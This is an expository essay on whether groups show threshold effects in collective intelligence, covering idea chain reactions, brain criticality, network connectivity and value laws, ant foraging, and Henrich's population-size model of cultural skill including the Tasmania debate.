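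Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, when nobody in 1940 had made one even twice as potent. The jump was so large because nuclear energy is far stronger than chemical energy and no source of intermediate strength lay between them. Older explosives also ran on chain reactions, so criticality hardly explains why nuclear weapons arrived so abruptly, although it does explain why an individual pile changes quickly. Anyone who expects AI to arrive as abruptly needs a separate argument.

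### Where ideas differ from neutrons

Neutrons are interchangeable, but an idea is worth little the second time someone has it. Yudkowsky conceded this in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. A self-improving AI can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so he didn't expect its growth to be as smooth and calculable as a nuclear pile's. He suggested taking a broad view and estimating the average multiplication factor. That is reasonable if the average holds steady as the chain grows, but there are good reasons to expect it to fall.

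People who work at the same time often find the same thing. Suppose an idea has ten good successors within easy reach, and each reader finds one of them at random. Ten readers will find 6.5 different successors on average. A hundred readers will almost certainly find all ten, so ten times as many readers find only about 50% more successors.

Good ideas also run out. Suppose k is 2 when all of a field's ideas are still undiscovered, and falls in proportion to the share left to find. It drops below 1 once people have found half of them, and the chain then dies out, typically with about 80% found. Epidemics end the same way, before everyone has caught the disease. In such a field, crossing the threshold leads to a higher but limited level of knowledge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how economists include both effects in growth models, calling duplication "stepping on toes"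 and exhaustion "fishing out".

Some ideas add to the stock of ideas left to find in a field, so that stock is not fixed. Calculus made a vast range of hard or impossible problems easy, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of idea an insight. He adds that insights cannot be repeated on demand, since nobody could reuse Newton's method of discovery to get a second calculus twice as powerful. Fields probably differ greatly in whether their stock refills as fast as people draw on it.

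Limited attention can stop a chain from growing even when there is no shortage of ideas. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each read at most 20 posts a day, and one reading in a hundred leads to a new post the next day. On the first day there is one post. Everyone reads it, which leads to ten posts on the second day. Everyone reads those too, which leads to 100 on the third. That is more than anyone can read in a day, so the members reach their combined limit of 20,000 readings and write 200 posts on the fourth day. They write 200 every day after that. By the fourth day, k, the average number of new posts each post leads to, has fallen from 10 to 1.

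The ceiling of 200 depends on the number of readers, so doubling the membership doubles it. Attention matters so much to the argument about AI because human readers are scarce and slow to produce, while a company can add AI agents as fast as it can pay for computers. If the group's output brings in more agents, the ceiling rises with the output. Otherwise, a network of agents will level off much as the forum did, but at a higher number.

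Many ideas are wrong, and people readily build on them. Suppose each idea leads to 1.2 others, of which 60% are right, and that right ideas never grow out of wrong ones. The number of ideas then grows by 20% a generation, but the number of right ones shrinks because each leads to only 0.72 further right ones. After ten generations, there are about six ideas for each seed, with an average of 0.04 right ones among them. The group is supercritical for ideas overall but subcritical for right ones, and many rumours follow the same pattern. Checking helps mainly by keeping people from working on errors, though it can't raise the share of first attempts that succeed. Automated search faces a similar problem when wrong candidates multiply faster than right ones.

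Ideas also differ from neutrons in that they can change the conditions under which later ideas spread, which could make their growth more explosive. In Fermi's pile, the team set k by adding layers and moving rods, and k stayed the same as the number of neutrons grew. But printing let each later idea reach more people, and a cheaper way to run AI agents lets people run more of them. If such ideas arrive often enough to outweigh the effects of duplicates, errors and exhausted fields, k rises as knowledge accumulates, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Nobody has measured k for a whole research community, partly because there is no agreed way to count ideas.

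### Brains near the critical point

Scientists have tried to measure k directly in networks of neurons, where it is the average number of further neurons that one firing neuron sets off. The critical brain hypothesis holds that these networks work close to k = 1. If k is well below 1, a signal fades before it has travelled far. If k is well above 1, almost any signal spreads until a large part of the network is firing, so a light touch and a loud noise produce much the same result. When k is far above 1, the activity resembles an epileptic seizure. The network can distinguish the widest range of signals when k is near 1, so a higher k is not always better.

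Much of the evidence concerns bursts of firing that neuroscientists call avalanches. A branching process at k = 1 produces avalanches of every size, and an avalanche a hundred times larger than another is about a thousand times rarer. When k is below 1, the largest avalanches are missing. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded activity in slices of rat cortex and found avalanche sizes that followed the k = 1 pattern. In a 2019 experiment on living rats, Zhengyu Ma and colleagues interfered with the animals' vision. Activity in the visual cortex moved away from the critical point and returned to it over about two days, as if some process were holding it there.

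Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on any of this. Avalanche sizes can follow a similar pattern for reasons unrelated to criticality, and random noise sometimes produces one if the experimenter counts only signals above a cut-off. Electrodes also pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region, which distorts estimates of k. Some estimates that correct for this are slightly below 1, at around 0.98 in awake animals. At that value, one firing leads to about fifty in all before the activity dies away, so the brain still amplifies signals a lot while keeping a small margin of safety against runaway activity.

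The hypothesis doesn't contradict Turing, because the brain's k is measured in firings and his was measured in ideas. A person whose neurons stay at k = 0.98 might still respond to one idea with ten. The hypothesis does offer a comparison for groups, because posts and messages are more like firings than ideas. About a fifth of the neurons in the cortex are inhibitory, meaning that they make other neurons less likely to fire. A forum or a network of AI agents that increased the number of replies to every message, without anything to inhibit further replies, could pass k = 1 and become worse at telling good messages from bad ones.

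## Connectivity: the point at which separate groups join into one network

An idea can spread only where links exist to carry it. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found that a network joins up quite suddenly as links appear in it at random.

Suppose the county of isolated villages described earlier has 1,000 villages, and each new road joins two of them picked at random. Every road has two ends, so the average number of links per village, c, is twice the number of roads divided by 1,000. With fewer than 500 roads, c is below 1 and the villages form small clusters. Soon after the 500th road, one cluster grows much larger than the others and begins to absorb them. Mathematicians call this cluster the giant component.

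Its size follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of villages in the giant component. A village has c roads on average, so it has cS roads on average leading into the component, and it lies outside only if it has none. When roads are random, the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share of villages outside, 1 − S, must equal that chance, so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

This equation always has the solution S = 0, and it has a second, positive solution only when c is above 1. The threshold is 1 for the same reason as in a chain of ideas, with c in place of k. A traveller exploring outward from one village finds c new roads on average at each stop. At c = 2, about a fifth of villages lie outside the giant component, the same fraction as the chains that die out at k = 2.

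| Roads | Average links per village (c) | Share of villages in the giant component (S) | Share of pairs that can reach each other through it (S²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 750 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The shares are exact only for a very large network, but they are close for 1,000 villages. The 250 roads after the 500th join more than half the villages into one network. The next 250 add about 21 percentage points, and the thousand roads between 1,500 and 2,500 add only five. Reaching the last few villages takes an average of nearly seven roads per village, or about 3,450 in total. After that, a new road can shorten journeys but cannot connect any more villages.

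In a bigger network the change looks more abrupt. If eight billion people had half a random link each on average, the largest connected group would contain about a hundred people. At one link each it would contain roughly four million, and at one and a half, 4.7 billion. S still rises continuously from zero, so no single link joins the world's population into one network.

### How real social networks differ

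People don't pick their friends at random, and this can raise or lower the threshold considerably. Suppose a population consists of groups of five who all know one another and nobody else. Everyone has four links, well above the threshold, yet no group can reach any other. Joining the groups depends on the number of links between them. If each group is treated as a single node, a giant component appears once groups average more than one outside link each, which is only 0.2 per person.

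Very well-connected people lower the threshold. Suppose one person in a hundred is a hub with twenty links, and that half of the rest have one link and half have none. The average is about 0.7 links per person, which would be too low for a giant component in Erdős and Rényi's network. But a random link has a good chance of leading to a hub, which has nineteen more, so a giant component forms containing about 15% of the population.

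Trade and marriage joined most neighbouring human groups well before writing, so human society passed this threshold too long ago to date. Online networks also pass it early. When researchers mapped Facebook in 2011, they found 99.9% of its 721 million active users in a single connected component. If joining separate groups brings a sudden gain in collective intelligence, people have mostly had it already, and AI agents that start out unconnected are a better place to look for a new one.

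Even in a joined network, a story dies out if too few of the people who hear it retell it, because it can spread only through the links people use to pass it on.

### What joining brings

Joining two groups lets information travel further, which is enough to solve some problems. Suppose one person in 10,000 can repair a certain pump. A cluster of ten people has about a 0.1% chance of including someone who can. A connected network of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one of 100,000 is practically certain to include someone. A small rise in the number of links could therefore turn a problem that hardly any group could solve into one that most could.

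The gain ends once a person is certain to reach an expert, and there is no gain if nobody knows how to repair the pump. It also depends on the person with the broken pump being able to find the expert and tell good advice from bad, since both travel along the same links. Too many links can even make a group worse at solving problems. The random-graph result only describes who can reach whom, so showing that a group's ability also has a threshold requires separate evidence.

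### Ants that need a crowd

Some of the best evidence comes from Pharaoh's ants. An ant that finds food lays a scented trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and add to it, but the scent evaporates quickly, so the trail disappears if too few ants use it.

Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001), in *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, tested whether a colony needs a minimum size to forage this way. As Myers (2006) describes in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations*, the researchers put a nest box inside a larger plastic box, placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm away, and counted the ants at the feeder at fixed intervals. They repeated this with colonies of different sizes and ran a control without the feeder to estimate how often ants would reach that spot by chance.

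In colonies of fewer than about 600 ants, ants found the sugar only by wandering into it, and the number at the feeder did not build up. Above 600, trails formed and lasted, and the number at the feeder rose with colony size, although some of the larger colonies still failed to form a trail. A large colony can sustain a trail that a small one can't, even though its individual ants are no cleverer.

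A second experiment tested whether a colony's history matters. The researchers put the feeder beside the nest, waited until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, and then moved it back to 50 cm. Colonies of 300 gained nothing from this head start. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with the head start and 2.6 without it. The spread was 3.3 in both cases, so the results of many trials overlapped, and the evidence that history matters is weaker than the evidence that colony size does.

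The researchers had a model that predicted both effects:

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx/(s + x)

Here n is the size of the colony and x is the number of ants at the food. Each of the other n − x ants finds the food alone at rate α, or by following the trail at rate βx, which rises with traffic. The last term is the total rate at which ants lose the trail. The rate per ant is s/(s + x), so ants get lost less often when the trail is busy.

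Whether a colony can keep a trail going may depend on how many ants are already on it. In an invented example, a colony of 500 has β = 0.001 and s = 10, and its ants almost never find the food alone (α is close to 0). With five ants on the trail, each recruits about 0.5 others per unit of time (0.001 × 495) and gets lost at a rate of 0.67 (10/15), so the trail fades. With twenty ants, each recruits 0.48 and gets lost at a rate of 0.33, so the trail grows. The tipping point is between ten and eleven ants. With the same β and s, a colony of fewer than 190 can't keep a trail at all, and one of more than 1,000 can start a trail from a single ant. Colonies between those sizes can keep a trail but need help to start it. Physicists call this dependence on past state hysteresis.

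A group can therefore be large enough for a better way of working but remain in the worse one until something disturbs it. Once it has switched, it can also shrink somewhat without switching back. Both states are bounded because a trail cannot recruit more ants than the colony has.

The critical size depends heavily on how the animals communicate. In *Comparing foraging behaviour of small and large honey-bee colonies*, Beekman, Sumpter and colleagues (2004) studied two colonies of about 6,000 bees and two of about 20,000, decoding the dances bees use to tell one another where flowers are. Over six days the small colonies used an average of 15 patches of flowers and the large ones 15.8, and the nectar was equally good. However, the large colonies foraged about twice as far in August, when food was scarce. Honey-bees pass on directions in person at the hive, so there is no trail to evaporate.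 A threshold could still exist well below 6,000 bees, and four colonies is a small sample.

Bumblebees rely mainly on what each worker learns for itself, and *Resilience of bumblebee foraging behavior despite colony size reduction* found that making colonies smaller didn't affect how they foraged. Among ants, according to the model in *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants*, each method of recruitment has its own minimum colony size. As a colony grows, it should move from solitary foraging to scent trails, sometimes through a stage in which ants lead others directly to the food. The number of minds in a group is therefore a poor guide to whether it has reached its threshold, unless we also know how long its messages last and how well its members manage alone.

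### Laws for the value of a network

Economists and engineers have a different reason to expect large gains from connection. A telephone becomes more useful as other people buy telephones. The best-known formula for this effect comes from Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent the Ethernet system for linking computers in the same building. A network of n members has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so if every pair is worth the same, the network's value grows roughly as n².

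Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argued that the law greatly overestimates a network's value, because most people care far more about some connections than others. They repeated the argument with the engineer Bob Briscoe in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006). Suppose each member's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. In a network of n members, the total for one member is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like the logarithm of n, so the whole network is worth about n log n.

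The difference between n² and n log n is easiest to see when two networks merge. In an example reported in CNET's *Researchers* (2005), merging two networks of 1,048,576 members each doubles their combined value under n² but raises it by only 5% under n log n.

David Reed, a computer scientist, argued instead that a network's value grows exponentially, because n members can form about 2^n groups. Taken literally, his law means that a network of 31 people is worth twice as much as a network of 30. But nearly all of those groups will never meet, so the formula counts groups that nobody wants. In the simplest law, named after the broadcaster David Sarnoff, a network's value is proportional to the size of its audience.

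| Law | Value grows as | What it counts | Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 members multiplies value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | Members | 2 |
| Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly | n log n | Contacts, each worth less than the one before | 2.2 |
| Metcalfe | n² | Possible pairs | 4 |
| Reed | 2^n | Possible groups | A number with 302 digits |

For decades nobody tested any of these laws. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006), Metcalfe admitted that his law had never been evaluated numerically and challenged his critics to try theirs on real networks. In 2013 he fitted n² to Facebook's revenue. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (2015) added the Chinese company Tencent and found that n² fitted the data from both companies better than the three rival laws did.

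Zhang and Xu (2023) repeated the test with more years of data in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*. They measured a network's value by its annual revenue and used monthly active users as n. For Facebook from 2004 to 2020, the typical error was 14.3% of the range with n log n, 5.7% with n² and 2.6% with n³. For Tencent, n³ also fitted better than n², and n⁴ fitted slightly better than n³. Data from two smaller networks, Weibo and LinkedIn, mostly fitted n² or n log n.

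This result is weaker evidence against n log n than it looks, because users and revenue grew over the same years and anything else that raised revenue would look like an effect of size. Facebook's revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020. Some of that rise may come from having more users to reach, and some from smartphones, better-targeted advertising and new products. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, had already warned that size might not be the only source of these networks' value. The online commentary *Metcalfe's Law* treats the result as strong evidence against n log n, though it adds that networks may have to become enormous before the effect matters much.

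Between 2018 and 2019, Tencent's users fell from 1.91 to 1.89 billion while its revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion. No law in which value depends only on the number of users, n, and rises with it is consistent with this. Comparing many networks of different sizes in the same year would be a better test, but revenue would still measure what advertisers and customers pay rather than how well a group solves problems.

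### Critical mass as a break-even point

Metcalfe used his formula to sell Ethernet cards. He told customers that small trial networks disappointed them because they were below "critical mass", by which he meant the size at which a network's value overtakes its cost. If each connection costs C and the value is A·N², the two are equal when C·N = A·N², or

N = C/A

Metcalfe's first card cost $5,000 in 1980. Suppose A is $100 (an invented figure). Twenty users would then pay $100,000 for a network worth $40,000, fifty would break even at $250,000, and a hundred would pay $500,000 for a network worth $1 million. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, which would have cut the break-even size from fifty users to ten.

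The number of users needed to break even depends on how the network's value grows with its size, as well as on the price of the card. If contacts decline in value as Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly suggest, and each member's best contact is worth $500, the 1980 card breaks even at about 12,400 users and the 1982 card at five.

A network doesn't change at its break-even point, unlike a uranium pile at its critical size. An Ethernet with 51 users works just like one with 49, except that buying it now makes sense. This can affect whether people join or leave, and so lead to a tipping point in adoption, depending on how they respond to the network's value.

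The break-even point also exists only if value rises faster than cost. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors assumed that costs would grow in proportion to the number of users and value in proportion to its square, so any network would eventually become profitable if it kept growing. Zhang and Xu found that costs at both companies rose roughly as n³ too. On their fitted curves, Facebook's costs are about 67% of its revenue at every size, so the curves never cross. The fitted curves miss Facebook's early losses, but size alone did less to make it profitable than the investors' argument implied.

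### Why rising value isn't a runaway

Each of these laws gives a network's value at a given size, but not how fast the network grows. Suppose a network with n users is worth n² and gains a million users every year. Its value quadruples between the first year and the second, but rises by only 21% between the tenth and the eleventh, and by 4% between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. The value is superlinear in size throughout, but its percentage growth keeps falling, so this is not runaway growth.

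Runaway growth requires the network's value to bring in more members. If new members join at a rate proportional to the network's total value, and that value is n², the growth equation has p = 2 and a finite-time singularity. Social networks have some of this feedback, since people join because others have joined, but the number of people who can join is limited. Zhang and Xu found that user numbers at Facebook and Tencent followed S-shaped curves, levelling off at about 3 billion and 2.2 billion respectively.

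Such ceilings are hard to predict. The same kind of curve, fitted to Facebook's earlier data in 2015, put the ceiling at 1.45 billion users, and Facebook had nearly twice that many by 2020. The newer curve has predicted user numbers better, but at its ceiling the cube law gives revenue of about $117 billion a year, and Facebook's parent company took in about $165 billion in 2024. The company's revenue kept growing after it had largely run out of new users, which is further evidence that size was only part of the cause.

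A network of AI agents could get past this kind of ceiling if its earnings paid for more agents, and its growth would then depend heavily on which law held. If value grows in proportion to n and the network spends all of it on new agents, the network grows exponentially. Under n log n, the percentage growth rate rises slowly, only doubling as the network goes from a million agents to a trillion. Under n², the same expansion would multiply the rate by a million.

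## How many connected people it takes to keep and improve skills

A group also has to keep what it already knows. When boatbuilders die, their skill is lost unless somebody has learned it, and learners usually end up a little less skilled than their teachers. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) calculates how many people must be able to learn from one another for a skill to improve over the generations instead of decaying.

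### Copying the best maker

Suppose a population has N bow-makers, and a maker's skill is the distance their bows shoot. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best maker. Learners see only part of what the best maker does, so the typical copy shoots α metres shorter than the best maker's bow. β measures how widely the copies vary. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the best maker.

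Henrich described the spread of copies with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. With that curve, the best of N makers beats the typical maker by β(0.577 + ln N) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation's typical maker falls α short of that best maker. The change in average skill per generation, Δz, is therefore

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

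The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having N people to choose from. They cancel at the critical population size:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If β is 1 metre and α is 7 metres, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. With 616 makers, the best bow shoots seven metres farther than the typical one, but copying loses the same distance, so skill stays the same. With 300 makers, the average bow's range falls by about 0.7 metres a generation.

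| α/β | Critical population size (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 makers (β = 1 metre) | Change per generation with 1,000 makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 m | +2.5 m |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 m | +0.5 m |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 m | −0.5 m |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 m | −1.5 m |

A population that shrinks from 4,000 makers to 1,000 keeps improving its easier skills but starts to lose some of the harder ones. N is the number of people who can learn from one another, so cutting the links between two halves of a population has the same effect as halving it.

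The critical size N* is very sensitive to α/β. Raising the ratio by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, doubles N*. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any craft, though he hoped archaeologists who replicate old tools might supply some.

The shape of the curve matters even more. Krist Vaesen, a philosopher who became the model's main critic, found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that a critical size still exists with an ordinary bell curve, but its value can be very different. For an easy skill with α/β = 2, N* is between four and five with either curve. For the bow-makers, an ordinary bell curve with the same average loss and the same spread raises N* from 616 to roughly two million, because it makes outstanding learners far rarer. Henrich and his co-authors consider the difference unimportant, and argue that repeatedly picking out the best tends to produce a Gumbel curve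 anyway. They may be right, but a figure like 616 still deserves little weight.

### What happens above the critical size

The equation for Δz simplifies to β ln(N/N*), which passes smoothly through zero at N = N*. A population of 600 bow-makers loses under three centimetres a generation, and one of 632 gains about as much. Nobody alive at the time would notice whether their population was above or below N*, but the difference would be plain after a few hundred generations.

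Above N*, skill grows by a constant amount each generation rather than accelerating, which corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation. A steady population of 6,160 makers adds 2.3 metres to the range of its bows every generation, a 4.6% gain when bows shoot 50 metres and 2.3% when they shoot 100. Extra people help less and less, so a thousand times as many makers would improve their bows only four times as fast. The model holds N fixed, so it leaves out any feedback from better tools to a larger population.

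Skill in Henrich's model still rises for ever. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, thought this unrealistic, because people who inherit more knowledge have more to learn before they can add to it. He cites an analysis of Nobel prizewinners and notable inventors in which the most productive age rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. When he let the copying loss grow in proportion to skill, every population levelled off, at

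z = β(0.577 + ln N)/α

where α is now the loss per unit of skill. With his values of 0.2 for α and 0.05 for β, 100 people level off at a skill of 1.30, 1,000 people at 1.87 and 10,000 at 2.45. This version has no critical size at all. A larger population just settles somewhat higher.

Mesoudi also simulated a series of separate inventions. Learners had to master each one before attempting the next, and their lifetime effort was limited. When they could pick the best version of each invention, knowledge rose with the logarithm of population size up to about 100 people and then stopped rising. When they copied everything from one expert, knowledge levelled off at around 1,000 people.

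In some of Mesoudi's runs, accumulated knowledge reduced the effort needed to learn and invent. Knowledge then grew slowly for many generations, rose sharply, and stopped at a ceiling. Of all these models' results, this is the closest to the sudden, self-reinforcing rise that writers on AI have in mind. The ceiling existed because Mesoudi didn't let the effort required fall below one unit. Without that minimum, he notes, knowledge would have kept accumulating to infinity. Whether such a take-off has a limit therefore depends on how little effort learning can require.

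### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans who arrived in the eighteenth century found about 4,000 people using some 24 tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and barbed spears. Henrich put N at about 1,000 by leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts. By his formula, a population of that size loses any skill with α/β above about 7.5.

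The clearest loss is bone tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Stone tools improved slightly, which is consistent with the model because it allows easier skills to improve.

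A cold, maritime climate doesn't explain the difference. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived further from the equator than the Tasmanians, yet they hunted with bows and detachable harpoons, fished with nets, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. They also kept in touch with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting tools. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people living on two islands off northern Australia, and they had little contact with the mainland.

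Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and mining ochre, all of which look harder. They also passed on many songs, dances and stories. These count as skills in Henrich's sense, because he had said in an earlier dispute (Henrich 2006) that he meant the word to include knowledge. However, rhythm and repetition can make a long song easier to learn than a craft with few steps.

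The two sides even describe the same Tasmanian boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the complex things Tasmanians still made, while Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women sometimes had to tow while swimming.

The fishing evidence is uncertain as well. Henrich mentions a proposal that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, though he points out that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He says his argument holds either way, because fishing would move from the skills Tasmanians lost to those they never developed. But a skill that never developed is weaker evidence for a critical size, because slow invention explains it without any decay. That leaves one isolated population with few tools and one well-documented loss, and neither side has measured how hard any of the skills was to copy. Henrich's side later deferred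 discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it.

### Larger populations, larger toolkits

In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a version of the model to study when ornaments, art and finer tools appeared. These became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago and appeared at different times elsewhere. According to Vaesen and colleagues, Powell's team estimated past population sizes from modern people's DNA to find when other regions reached the density Europe had when this change began. The dates roughly matched the first signs of similar behaviour in several regions, but not in southern, central or northern Asia.

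Vaesen and colleagues object that, according to newer DNA estimates, populations were shrinking at the time of the change in Africa and were at a historic low at the time of the change in Europe. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, including all three members of the 2009 team, replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that DNA can't easily distinguish a large population from a divided one. Division makes a population's genes look more diverse, so the population looks larger, but it also makes learning harder. This is a good reason to distrust the newer estimates, but it weakens the original ones too.

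They also disagree about what the theory predicts. Vaesen and colleagues say that complexity should rise whenever a population grows, not only when it reaches a critical size. But in Henrich's formula, any one skill improves only once the population passes that skill's critical size, so growth from 100 people to 300 would only slow the decay of a skill that needs 616. Skills with lower critical sizes would start to improve, though, so an archaeologist looking at everything a population made might well see gradual progress.

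Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing gear of ten island societies in Oceania. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool; Tonga, with 17,500, had 55; and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, a tenfold increase in population was associated with a little under twice as many kinds of tool. Individual islands varied widely around this trend. Yap had 43 kinds with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. The number of tools doesn't obviously jump at any particular population size, but a jump would be easy to miss in ten points this scattered.

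*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that larger populations tended to have more tools and more complicated ones, this time among 40 farming and herding peoples. However, when Vaesen and colleagues collected the eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation, only these two supported population size. Four of the other six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail.

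Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies used census figures for peoples who were in close contact with their neighbours. A band of 200 people who trade, marry and hunt with twenty other bands may have an N in the thousands. They cite Texas, where one study found that the variety of stone points depended on environmental risk and had no link with population. The bow and arrow had reached Texas from outside, and without that contact people there could not have adapted it to their needs.

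This point is fair and follows from the model, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because a critic who finds a small population with complicated tools can always be told that N was larger than it looked. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring contact separately, before they look at the tools. Contact is easier to measure on islands, which is one reason to give Oceania more weight than its ten cases would otherwise deserve.

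Even a firm link between population size and tools would not show what causes it. Large societies have specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can learn things that a part-time one can't. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation reduces the number of people practising each craft, so it should make skills decay in Henrich's model, yet it probably makes tools more complicated. Neither of the two favourable studies accounted for specialisation.

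### Whom people really copy

Henrich's formula assumes that everyone copies the best maker. Vaesen and colleagues reply that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if people learn only from their parents or only by following the majority.

Henrich anticipated part of this objection. He calculated that if some learners copy the best maker and the rest copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same. His calculation assumes that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If it loses as much as copying an expert, N* rises, but only moderately. When one learner in ten copies the best maker, the pool that produces new masters is about a tenth as large, so the bow-makers would need at most about 6,200 people instead of 616. The objection therefore succeeds only if almost no learners copy experts.

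Fieldwork suggests that people learn some skills from experts other than their parents. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, but the same study reported that young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from well-known shamans. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, so they can't all have learned to use it from their parents. In another study from the region, people said they had learned their food taboos from their parents, yet adults' taboos didn't match their parents'. Henrich and colleagues conclude that children start with their parents' methods and switch later if they meet somebody clearly better. The evidence for switching is good, but it is often less clear whether people switch to the most skilled person they know or just to someone older or nearby.

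### Groups in the laboratory

Unlike archaeologists, experimenters can set group size exactly. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, after showing them how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups improved the arrowhead more often and were better at keeping the net from deteriorating.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had participants pass skills down ten laboratory generations, with each learner able to study the work of either one person or five. On an image-editing task that started with beginners, skill improved only in the chains with five teachers. On a climbing-knot task that started with trained experts, skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster with one teacher. In terms of Henrich's formula, the critical size was below five for image editing and above five for the knots.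 These results fit a threshold, but the experiment tested only two group sizes, and a gradual effect of size would produce the same pattern.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with paper planes. They recruited 543 students and ran chains of eight generations, in which each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation and then built one. Over the generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer in chains where students studied one person's planes and 0.22 metres longer where they studied two people's, but 0.23 metres shorter where they studied four people's. Students who each built eight planes alone gained 1.38 metres.

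The larger groups had every advantage that Henrich's theory requires. Their planes varied more, and the best plane in their first generation flew further. Fay and colleagues gave everyone the same viewing time per plane, so lack of time wasn't the problem. But students in larger groups copied less accurately, perhaps because four planes, four distances and four folding methods are too much to remember. Their planes also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

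The experiments differ in how easily learners could ignore bad work. Derex's players saw the scores and chose one person's design to look at. Muthukrishna's participants also saw scores, and in the knot task most of them watched a single teacher. Fay's students had to look at every plane. Henrich assumes in his formula that learners can find the best maker without effort, and these results suggest that the formula's predictions depend heavily on that assumption. Someone who picks a maker to copy at random gets an average one, however many there are. In a real population of 1,000, people have to rely on reputation to find the best makers, and where reputation is unreliable, extra people may add more confusion than skill.

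### A step for each skill, a slope for the whole toolkit

Suppose people could learn a hundred skills, with α/β spread evenly from 0 to 10. By Henrich's formula, a population keeps every skill whose ratio is below 0.577 + ln N. A population of 100 would keep about 52 skills, 1,000 people would keep 75, and 10,000 would keep 98. Each skill has a sharp threshold, but the number of skills kept rises smoothly, by about 23 for every tenfold increase in population. Counting tools therefore could never reveal the thresholds, even if the theory were exactly right.

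Researchers mostly find that cultural complexity changes smoothly with population size. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 history of opening moves in the board game Go, says that cultural complexity generally rises with the logarithm of population size, but that music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations. Birdsong shows a similar pattern. According to *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity*, a 2025 review, island birds often have simpler songs than their mainland relatives, and small populations of Dupont's lark have smaller repertoires than large ones.

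Models differ more than the data do on how the number of connected people affects skills. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) again finds logarithmic growth when everyone can learn from everyone. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), groups combine one another's inventions, and small changes in population have disproportionately large effects. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (2014) simulated populations of 100, 225 and 400 and found practically no difference between them. The shape of the curve depends on how the modeller assumes inventions build on one another, and excavated tools rarely show which assumption is right.

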